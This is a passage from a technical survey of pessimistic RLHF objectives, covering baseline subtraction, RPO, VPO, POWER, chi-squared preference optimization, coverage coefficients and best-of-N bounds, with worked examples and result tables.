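Other critics doubt that developers should want this kind of restraint. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. Another replied that past behaviour may be a reliable guide to a new situation wherever past rewards are. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

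Leaving out the optimizer makes the safety case stronger but lowers the limit on how capable the system can be. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), two of the same authors reject several arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival. Their case covers only an imitator with no optimizer that could seek out its rare mistakes.

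## The baseline inside pessimistic objectives

Developers can also apply the pessimistic imitator's caution to a learned reward. Many reward functions fit a fixed set of comparisons about equally well, but they can differ widely on responses that people seldom compared. A pessimistic objective scores each policy with the reward function least favourable to it, so a policy gets credit only for rewards that the data support. Because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, the objective also has to subtract another policy's reward.

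### Why the objective needs a baseline

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so subtracting 1,000, or any other constant, from every reward leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Without an outside limit on rewards, every policy's worst-case average reward is therefore minus infinity, and the objective can't rank policies.

Subtracting the average reward of a fixed policy solves this:

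$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{sub}}}[r] \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons well enough, and $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ is the subtracted baseline. Adding a constant to the reward now does not change the objective, even if the constant differs between prompts, because both policies answer the same prompts.

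With a single reward function, subtracting the baseline's score lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. A pessimistic objective scores each policy with the reward function that is worst for that policy, so the amount subtracted varies from policy to policy. The choice of baseline can therefore change which policy ranks highest.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and all rewards lie between 0 and 2. The comparisons show that a's reward exceeds b's by 0.8 to 1.2, but none of them includes c. The table gives the smallest possible value of each response's reward minus the baseline's.

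| Response | Subtracting a | Subtracting b | Subtracting c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| b | −1.2 | 0 | −2 |
| c | −2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Best choice | a | a | c |

When response b is the baseline whose value is subtracted, a is certain to be at least 0.8 better than the baseline, while c could be 1.2 worse. When c is the baseline instead, choosing a risks a loss of 1.2, because a could be worth 0.8 while c is worth 2. Only c is then certain to be no worse than the baseline, so the cautious choice is to copy c, even if the data don't cover it and nobody has evaluated it.

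If $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ gives b and c 50% each, the best policy gives a and c 50% each. It replaces b with a because the data show that a is better, and it keeps c at 50% because changing that share could be a loss.

Without a baseline, the worst cases would be 0.8 for a and 0 for the other two, so a would still win. That result depends on knowing that no reward is below 0, which we can't learn from comparisons.

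### From a reference vector to a policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features of a response. They subtracted a fixed "reference vector" $v$ from the features. With $\bar\phi_\pi$ for a policy's average features and $\hat\theta$ for the best-fitting weights, the pessimistic score is

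$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; f\, \big\lVert (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2} (\bar\phi_\pi - v) \big\rVert .$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the features of the compared responses differed, $f$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The second term is large when a policy differs from $v$ in a direction that the comparisons rarely tested.

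Zhu and colleagues give an example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them can't reveal its weight. If $v$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.0001, the norm for the first response is about 100. If $v$ is instead the second response's feature vector, the norm is about 1, because the first feature cancels. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

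The paper also remarks that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the resulting policy. This is true for a fixed reward, but $v$ also appears inside the penalty's norm. If a, b and c each have a separate feature, setting $v$ to c's features makes the penalty zero for c and very large for a and b when $\lambda$ is small. The choice of $v$ then decides the result, as in the table.

Pessimism itself can make a large difference. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons are used. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

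*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaced the vector with the average reward of a reference distribution, which is $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ in the objective above. It also allowed any class of reward functions, including functions of a whole sequence of actions. Its algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then selects the policy with the largest worst-case lead over the baseline.

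The guarantee bounds how far this policy can fall short of a comparator policy $\pi_c$. The bound is proportional to $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the *pair* $(\pi_c, \pi_{\text{sub}})$. This coefficient measures how large the error in the estimated gap between the two policies could be, relative to the typical error on the pairs that people compared.

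In the example with a, b and c, suppose all the data are comparisons of a with b. The coefficient is then 1 for the pair (a, b) but infinite for (a, c), because a reward function can be exactly right about every comparison in the data and still be wrong about c. If only 1% of the data compared a with b, and the rest contained no information about the gap between them, the coefficient for (a, b) would be 10.

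### Never worse than the baseline

If the comparator is the subtracted baseline itself, the coefficient is zero, and Zhan and colleagues obtain a simple promise: with high probability, the selected policy earns at least as much true reward as the baseline. The proof takes three steps:

1. The baseline's lead over itself is zero under every reward function, so the best worst-case lead is at least zero.
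2. The selected policy achieves that best worst-case lead.
3. If the true reward function is in $\mathcal{R}$, the selected policy's true lead is no smaller than its worst-case lead, so it is at least zero.

This argument does not require the data to cover the baseline. Coverage matters only for doing better than the baseline. In the example, subtracting c leads to choosing c, which is no worse than c.

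Cheng and colleagues (2022) had already subtracted a baseline's value in standard offline reinforcement learning, where the data record rewards directly and the subtraction is optional. Zhan and colleagues explain that Cheng and colleagues used it to obtain a robustness result. Their approach, relative pessimism, maximizes a policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline instead of its worst-case reward. The three steps above show why the result is robust. The guarantee still holds if $\mathcal{R}$ is larger than necessary, though the policy becomes more conservative, but it can fail if $\mathcal{R}$ is so small that it excludes the true reward.

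Maximizing worst-case reward and maximizing worst-case improvement over the baseline (relative pessimism) can select different responses. Suppose the baseline always gives a response whose reward is known only to lie between 0 and 2, and an alternative is worth exactly 0.5. Maximizing worst-case reward selects the alternative, because the baseline's response could be worth 0. Relative pessimism keeps the baseline's response, because switching could lose as much as 1.5. Relative pessimism therefore protects against doing worse than the baseline, but not against a harmful baseline. Comparisons between responses give information only about differences in reward, so they support only relative pessimism unless something else fixes the level of reward.

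The guarantee also assumes that the available policies include the baseline and that the algorithm finds the best of them. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their max-min step is computationally hard in general.

### How subtraction becomes imitation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turned a similar objective into an ordinary training loss. They removed the hard boundary around $\mathcal{R}$ and penalized reward functions for fitting the data badly:

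$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \Big\{ \eta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{sub}}}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big) + L(r) \Big\}$$

Here $L(r)$ is the average loss of $r$ in predicting the recorded choices, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. The reference policy appears in the formula separately from the subtracted baseline, which the paper calls the "baseline policy". The KL term is included mainly to make the problem easy to solve.

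The derivation begins by swapping the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if the class of reward functions is compact and satisfies a convexity condition. For a fixed $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ is then the usual KL-penalized optimum, and its penalized reward is $\beta \log Z$. What remains is

$$\min_{r} \Big\{ \eta \Big( \beta \log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{sub}}}[r] \Big) + L(r) \Big\}.$$

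The formula for the optimum also gives $r = \beta \log (\pi_r / \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this cancels $\log Z$ in the first part. It cancels in $L(r)$ too, because that loss uses only differences in reward. After dropping a constant, the loss for the model $\pi$ is

$$\eta\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sub}}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

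The first term is the loss for imitating $\pi_{\text{sub}}$, and the second is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Subtracting the baseline's reward leads to imitation because the least favourable reward function is one that rates the baseline highly, and the best policy for such a function makes the baseline's responses more likely.

The imitation term fixes a weakness of DPO. DPO's loss depends on how far training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even while both become less likely. Changing $\beta$ alters the strength of each update but not its direction. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses, a, b and c, where the only recorded comparison is between a and b, and a won. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and c is the worst. DPO's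 loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a has more than zero, so a policy that splits its probability equally between a and c minimizes the loss just as well as one that always produces a.

Adding the imitation term removes this freedom, but the result depends on the baseline:

| Responses to imitate | Result of minimizing the loss |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | b at 0%, with any split between a and c that leaves a above zero |
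| The preferred response, a | a at 100% |
| The reference policy | c at exactly 10%, with a and b sharing the rest |
| The response nobody compared, c | c approaching 100% |

Liu and colleagues work out the cases of DPO and the preferred response. The other two cases follow because DPO's loss doesn't depend on c, so the imitation term alone determines c's probability. These results match the earlier example, where the pessimistic policy kept c at its baseline probability.

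### What the bound depends on

Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their policy falls short of a comparator $\pi_c$ by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \left[ \frac{\sqrt{6}}{4}\, (1+e^{R})^2\, (C^2 + 1)\, \iota \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_c \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right].$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $C$ is the coverage coefficient for the pair $(\pi_c, \pi_{\text{sub}})$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the number of distinguishable reward functions. The subtracted baseline affects the bound only through $C$, and the reference policy only through the KL term. The bound is therefore looser for comparators that are far from the reference.

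Suppose $R$ is 2, there are 1,000 candidate reward functions, and developers have 60,000 comparisons and accept a 1% chance of failure. With $C = 1$, the coverage term is 1.19, more than half of the largest possible shortfall. With $C = 2$, it is 2.98, so the bound is vacuous. A comparator 10 nats from the reference adds only 0.04. In this example, choosing a baseline that the data cover matters far more than choosing a comparator near the reference.

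The bound is looser for realistic reward models. Even at $C = 1$, it becomes vacuous once there are about a trillion distinguishable reward functions, a number that 40 on-off settings are enough to produce. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the baselines affect the shortfall than for certifying a particular model.

The softer objective also weakens the guarantee relative to the baseline. When the comparator is $\pi_{\text{sub}}$, $C$ is zero but the "+1" remains. In the same example, the trained policy could be 0.60 worse than the baseline, or slightly more if the baseline is not the reference. The bound also grows with $C^2$, while Zhan and colleagues' bound grows with $C$, because Liu and colleagues choose $\eta$ without using $C$. Dividing their $\eta$ by $C$ would make the coverage term proportional to $C$ again, but developers seldom know the value of $C$.

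### Experiments with preferred responses as the baseline

Liu and colleagues used the dataset's preferred responses as $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ in their experiments. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one from the Mistral family on a dataset with about 60,000 prompts and one from the Gemma family on a much smaller dataset. RPO and DPO used the same settings except for RPO's added term, with $\eta = 0.005$. GPT-4 judged each model's responses to 150 held-out prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are standard tests of chat models, also judged by GPT-4.

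| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| Win rate against each other | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO did better in every row, but mostly by a small margin. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 percentage points, so neither direct comparison is strong evidence by itself. The preferred responses also stayed much more likely during training under RPO than under DPO. RPO's loss directly trains the model to do this, so the result confirms that the added term works as designed but doesn't measure the true reward.

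### The SFT model as the baseline

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) sets the missing zero point by requiring the average reward of a chosen "calibration policy" to be zero, which has the same effect as subtracting that policy's reward. With a fixed dataset, the method then favours reward functions under which even the best policy scores low. The resulting loss has the same form as RPO's, with the calibration policy in place of $\pi_{\text{sub}}$, and Cen and colleagues interpret RPO as corresponding to one choice of calibration policy.

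The suggested calibration policy is either the reference model, typically the SFT model, or the preferred answers. With the reference model, the added term is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which reverses the order of the usual RLHF penalty and mainly keeps the reference's common responses from becoming rare. When developers can collect new comparisons during training, the method reverses the sign of the term, which pushes the model away from the calibration policy and encourages exploration.

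The paper's theorem for a fixed dataset also has a $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate when rewards are linear in known features. However, one of its terms measures the gap between the calibration policy and the trained policy. Nobody knows the trained policy in advance, and the paper's general upper bound on this term is small only if the comparisons vary enough in every feature direction.

Cen and colleagues tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with three language models. Accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training steps with DPO but stayed stable with their method. They also ran simulations with 10 possible responses, using the same policy as the reference, data policy and calibration policy. On average over 50 runs, the method came closer to the best reward than ordinary reward fitting did.

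The SFT model is a natural baseline if the aim is to avoid making that model worse. But if the comparisons came from other models, the data may not cover the SFT model's responses, and training will tend to preserve behavior that the data doesn't test. The preferred responses are always in the data, but using them as the baseline doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be at least as good as the SFT model.

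### A subtracted baseline without a reference policy

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) presents POWER, a method that subtracts a baseline but has no reference policy. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. Its bound has a term of at most about $\log(L|V|)$ instead of the comparator's distance from the reference, where $L$ is the maximum response length and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this is about 18, however unlikely the comparator's responses were under the starting model.

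POWER also uses the preferred responses as its baseline, which protects it from lucky comparisons. Suppose a good response wins many comparisons and a poor one appears only once. If their rewards differ by 1, the poor response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian constructed such a problem in which DPO and several related methods lose more than 0.15, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, at least about 10% of the time. POWER finds the best available policy if $\eta$ exceeds a threshold, about 0.05 for 100 comparisons.

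POWER can fail under the opposite kind of bad luck. In the second problem, the starting model is already the best available policy, but its best response appears rarely in the data and loses those comparisons by chance. Training can then reduce performance by more than 0.1 with DPO plus an imitation term, and by more than 0.2 with POWER. Neither result contradicts the guarantees, which compare the trained model only with policies that the data cover.

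Their remedy, dynamic labels, gradually adjusts the recorded preferences so that rarely compared pairs stop affecting training. The model keeps roughly its initial preferences on those pairs, which in effect restores the starting model as a baseline where data are scarce.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B models. The "base" runs fine-tuned the pretrained model, then trained it on an existing preference dataset. The "instruct" runs started from Meta's chat model and trained it on its own responses, ranked by a reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

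| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

Adding imitation to DPO helped in only one of the four settings, so the small advantage Liu and colleagues found is not reliable. POWER did better than DPO in all four. DPO with imitation and POWER both imitate the preferred responses, so the choice of baseline can't explain the difference between them. POWER also removes the reference policy and adjusts for response length, and either change could be responsible. Dynamic labels improved the results further in every setting.

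### Can a pessimistic reward replace the KL penalty?

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep the reward model separate and make it pessimistic before training the policy. They first fit an ordinary reward model. They then repeatedly draw 64 responses from the SFT model, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and lower its score relative to a typical SFT response. The reward model must still predict the recorded comparisons well. Finally, they train a policy on this pessimistic reward model using PPO with no KL penalty.

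They tested this on summarization with models of 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, changing only the reward model raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%. This is good evidence that a pessimistic reward can prevent the collapse that a KL penalty usually prevents. The standard method scored almost the same, 40.2%, so the result doesn't show that the new method produces better summaries. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the new method had a larger lead, scoring 98.3% against 91.8% for PPO with the penalty and 95.0% for DPO. RPO scored below DPO on both tasks,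 which is further evidence that its advantage is not reliable.

The method still uses the SFT model as the subtracted baseline and as the source of the responses whose scores the second stage lowers. Xu and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the bound no longer depends on the comparator's distance from the reference. But their theorem covers only policies that use best-of-$n$ sampling from the SFT model. With $n = 64$, such a policy is at most 3.2 nats from the SFT model, so the restriction limits that distance much as the KL term did.

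The PPO policy ended 114 nats from the reference, and the theorem does not cover it. A policy that far away could always produce a kind of response that the reference produces only once in about $10^{49}$ responses. Closeness to the reference therefore gives no practical protection, so safety depends on whether the reward model stays pessimistic about responses unlike those it learned to mark down. The win rates suggest that it did on average in these two tasks, but rare, severe failures could still occur.

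## Coverage: what the baseline puts within reach

Coverage coefficients measure coverage by dividing the probability that a policy gives a response by the probability that the baseline gives it. The pessimistic bounds above use a coefficient for a pair of policies. Many other theorems use a simpler one for a single comparator policy and assume that the compared responses came from the reference policy.

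### Coverage coefficients

For one prompt, the average coefficient of a comparator $\pi_c$ is

$$C(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_c}\left[\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi_c \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coverage coefficient is 1 if the comparator and reference policies are identical. If the comparator always gives one response, the coefficient is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference.

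The coefficient limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error on the comparator's responses to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. An error of 0.1 can therefore grow to at most 0.5 when $C$ is 25.

A stricter version, $C_\infty$, takes the largest ratio instead of the average. Suppose the reference gives a certain response one time in a million, and a comparator gives it 0.1% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference. The comparator's largest ratio is 1,000, but its average coefficient is about 2. A theorem that requires a small $C_\infty$ would exclude this comparator, while one that requires a small $C$ would not.

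Some theorems require a small coefficient only for the comparator (single-policy coverage), while others require one for every policy that training could produce, including absurd ones (all-policy coverage). If the reference gives each token of some 40-token response a probability of 10%, a policy that always produces that response has a coefficient of $10^{40}$. All-policy coefficients for language models are therefore usually far too large to be useful.

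A typical single-policy guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; B\,\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)}{N}} \qquad \text{for every } \pi_c,$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $N$ is the number of comparisons and $B$ collects the other constants. In words, the trained policy competes with the best policy that the data cover. This means little if every covered policy is poor. Suppose all the reference's common responses have a true reward of at most 0.2, and the only good response, worth 1, has a probability of one in a billion. With $B = 1$ and 60,000 comparisons, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 129 against the policy that always gives the good response. A trained model that scores 0.2 satisfies the guarantee completely.

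Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can benefit from the existence of a well-covering distribution even if it receives no data from that distribution. This holds if the distribution covers all the policies under consideration and the learner's value functions meet a further condition. A distribution that covers only the best policy is not enough. Developers who train language models have an advantage over that learner, since they can sample from the baseline.

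#### Tokens and whole responses

As with quantilizing token by token, small ratios at each step can multiply into an enormous one for the whole sequence. If the comparator doubles the probability of one action at each of 40 steps, the ratio for the sequence is $2^{40}$.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare the ratio for whole sequences with the ratio for state-action pairs, which measures how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there. They prove that the smaller state-action ratio is enough even when the data contain only a total reward for each sequence, though the guarantee weakens by factors that grow polynomially with sequence length. They extend the result to DPO.

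How much this helps depends on what counts as a state. If the state is only the step number, the state-action ratio in the example is 2. For a language model writing a response, the state is normally all the text so far. Reaching the last state and choosing the last token then means producing the whole response, so the ratio is again $2^{40}$. The exponential reduction is possible only when many histories lead to the same state, as they might for an agent moving around a building.

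### Why DPO needs more coverage than online training

DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, while online RLHF also samples new responses from the current model and computes the KL penalty on them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference affects how much coverage each method needs.

DPO estimates the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Song and colleagues construct a case in which this estimate is accurate on average over responses sampled from the reference, but the policy is arbitrarily bad under the KL-penalized objective.

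A numerical version has three responses. The reference gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third almost no probability. The first two both have a true reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If DPO underestimates both rewards by just 0.01, each probability falls from 50% to 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, for which there are no data. If the reference gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite.

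Giving the third response a tiny positive probability under the reference, as a real language model would, hardly helps. If that probability is one in a trillion, the KL divergence is finite, at 2.3 nats, but the third response still ends up with a probability of 9.5%. Its reward estimate can also be badly wrong without noticeably changing the average error.

Online training limits the probability of the third response in two ways. Developers usually clip or normalize the learned reward, which bounds it, and the KL penalty applies to whatever the model currently produces. If the learned reward is 0 for the first two responses and at most 1 for the third, the KL-penalized optimum gives the third a probability of at most about 1 in 45 million.

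More generally, suppose learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimum's penalized reward is at least the reference's, so its penalty can't exceed the largest possible gain in reward:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \leq \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues therefore need the reference to cover only the policies inside this KL ball, whereas for DPO it must cover all policies. The shortfall is at most proportional to the relevant coverage constant times the reward model's root-mean-square error.

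But the ball can be large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, its radius is 20 nats, so a policy inside it can produce in every response something that the reference produces once in 485 million responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ratios inside the ball can be exponentially large, and they conjecture that a KL penalty can't provide a single-policy guarantee.

They also tested HyPO, a hybrid that adds a KL penalty, computed on the model's own samples, to DPO. It requires no new preference labels. The table shows results for summarizing Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs.

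| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

The result supports the explanation, since the methods differ only in the added penalty. Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rates remained below those reported for PPO. HyPO also did not keep the model among responses that the baseline covers well. By Jensen's inequality, a policy with KL divergence $K$ has a coefficient $C$ of at least $e^{K}$. HyPO's divergence was 27.1 nats, so its coefficient is at least 570 billion, which makes the bound on the reward model's error useless.

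### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a single-policy guarantee by changing one function in DPO. The new loss for a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

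DPO's link function, which converts a probability ratio into a reward estimate, is $\log z$ alone. Huang and colleagues also clip the difference between the two estimates to a fixed range.

#### Why the link function matters

The trained policy can look better than it is by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$. A KL penalty may be much too small to offset this error. In the earlier example with an exploit, the KL-penalized optimum was only 5.4 nats from the riskier reference, but its $\chi^2$ was about 4,260, so the reward error could grow 65-fold.

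A chi-squared penalty grows with $C$ itself, and for any $C$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} \;\leq\; \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The penalty therefore cancels all of the possible overestimate except $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, whichever policy training selects. The trained policy's coverage drops out of the bound, and only the comparator's is left. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi_c)} + \beta\, C(\pi_c) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

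Setting $\beta$ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}$ makes the whole expression proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}$.

The $z$ term in the link function comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the $\log z$ term comes from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, which would break the step that lets DPO avoid a separate reward model. With the new link function, the optimal policy multiplies a response's baseline probability by at most about $1 + R/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of rewards. Under a KL penalty alone, the factor can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are about 21 with the new link function and 485 million with the KL penalty.

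#### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of four responses. An ordinary response has a reward of 0.5, two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and a fourth response has a reward of 0. With 100 comparisons and the probabilities below, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Training may then produce a reward function that reverses the rewards of the two rare responses. The table gives the resulting policies for $\beta = 0.1$.

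| Response | True reward | Reference | DPO | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 50% | 40.2% | 93.4% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0.5% | Below 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, worthless, rated best | 0 | 0.5% | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common, worthless | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Average true reward | | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.467 |

Both methods use the same mistaken reward function, but DPO ends up below the reference while the chi-squared method comes close to the best well-covered response. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 lifts DPO's average to 0.416, but a larger $\beta$ also keeps more of the reference's worthless responses. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO's shortfall shrinks far more slowly than the chi-squared method's as data accumulate.

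They also prove that adding an imitation term to DPO, as RPO does, fails to give a single-policy guarantee in general. The proof of RPO's guarantee relied on a convexity condition that real language models don't satisfy.

#### Results and limits

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs for each setting.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
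|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setup for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. The chi-squared method's advantage appears when developers train for too long or set the penalty too low. The method is therefore more forgiving of poor settings, which is valuable when nobody can measure the true reward, but the results don't show that a well-tuned DPO model is much worse. The chi-squared method also lost 8 points by the fourth pass at $\beta = 0.05$.

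Choosing the best $\beta$ requires knowing $C(\pi_c)$. Developers who don't know it can choose $\beta$ from the amount of data alone, but the bound then grows with $C(\pi_c)$ instead of $\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}$. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that covering the solution isn't enough when no single reward can explain the preferences, because showing that a policy is unbeatable also requires data about its rivals. They construct two problems in which the reference covers an unbeatable policy with a ratio of at most 2, yet every algorithm fails on at least one of them, however much data it has.

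### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

For a task with recognizably best answers, a simpler measure is available. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as

$$C_{\text{resp}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. For each prompt, the fraction is the average number of samples needed to get an optimal response. A smaller value is better.

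This is the same kind of ratio as before. If the comparator policy gives only optimal responses, in the same proportions as the baseline, each of them is $1/\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)$ times as likely as under the baseline, so the comparator's average and worst-case coefficients are equal.

Best-of-N sampling fails only if none of its $N$ samples is optimal. This gives

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1 - \pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x))^N\big] \leq \frac{C_{\text{resp}}}{N}.$$

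Suppose the baseline answers two equally common prompts optimally with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001. The mean success rate is 25%, but response coverage is $(2 + 1{,}000)/2 = 501$. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, the bound gives $N = 5{,}010$ samples. About 1,609 are enough under the exact formula, because the easy prompt almost never fails, so the hard one can fail up to 20% of the time without the average exceeding 10%.

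If the baseline instead succeeded on each prompt 25% of the time, the mean success rate would be almost the same, but response coverage would be 4 and nine samples would be enough. The hardest prompts dominate the measure. A single prompt that the baseline can never answer makes response coverage infinite, even if best-of-N works well on all the others.

Policy optimization has a further difficulty, since it samples from the changing model, whose coverage can get worse during training.

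#### Good coverage of a bad maximum

"Optimal" here means optimal under the reward in use. If that reward is flawed, good coverage of its maximum is a hazard. The riskier reference from the exploit example gives the exploit a probability of 1 in 10,000. With that reference, best-of-100 returns the good response 99% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time. Best-of-10,000 returns the exploit 63% of the time, even though its average proxy reward is higher.

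Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give bounds for this trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a reward model with root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the baseline's responses, best-of-N falls short of a comparator by at most about

$$\frac{C(\pi_c)\, \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

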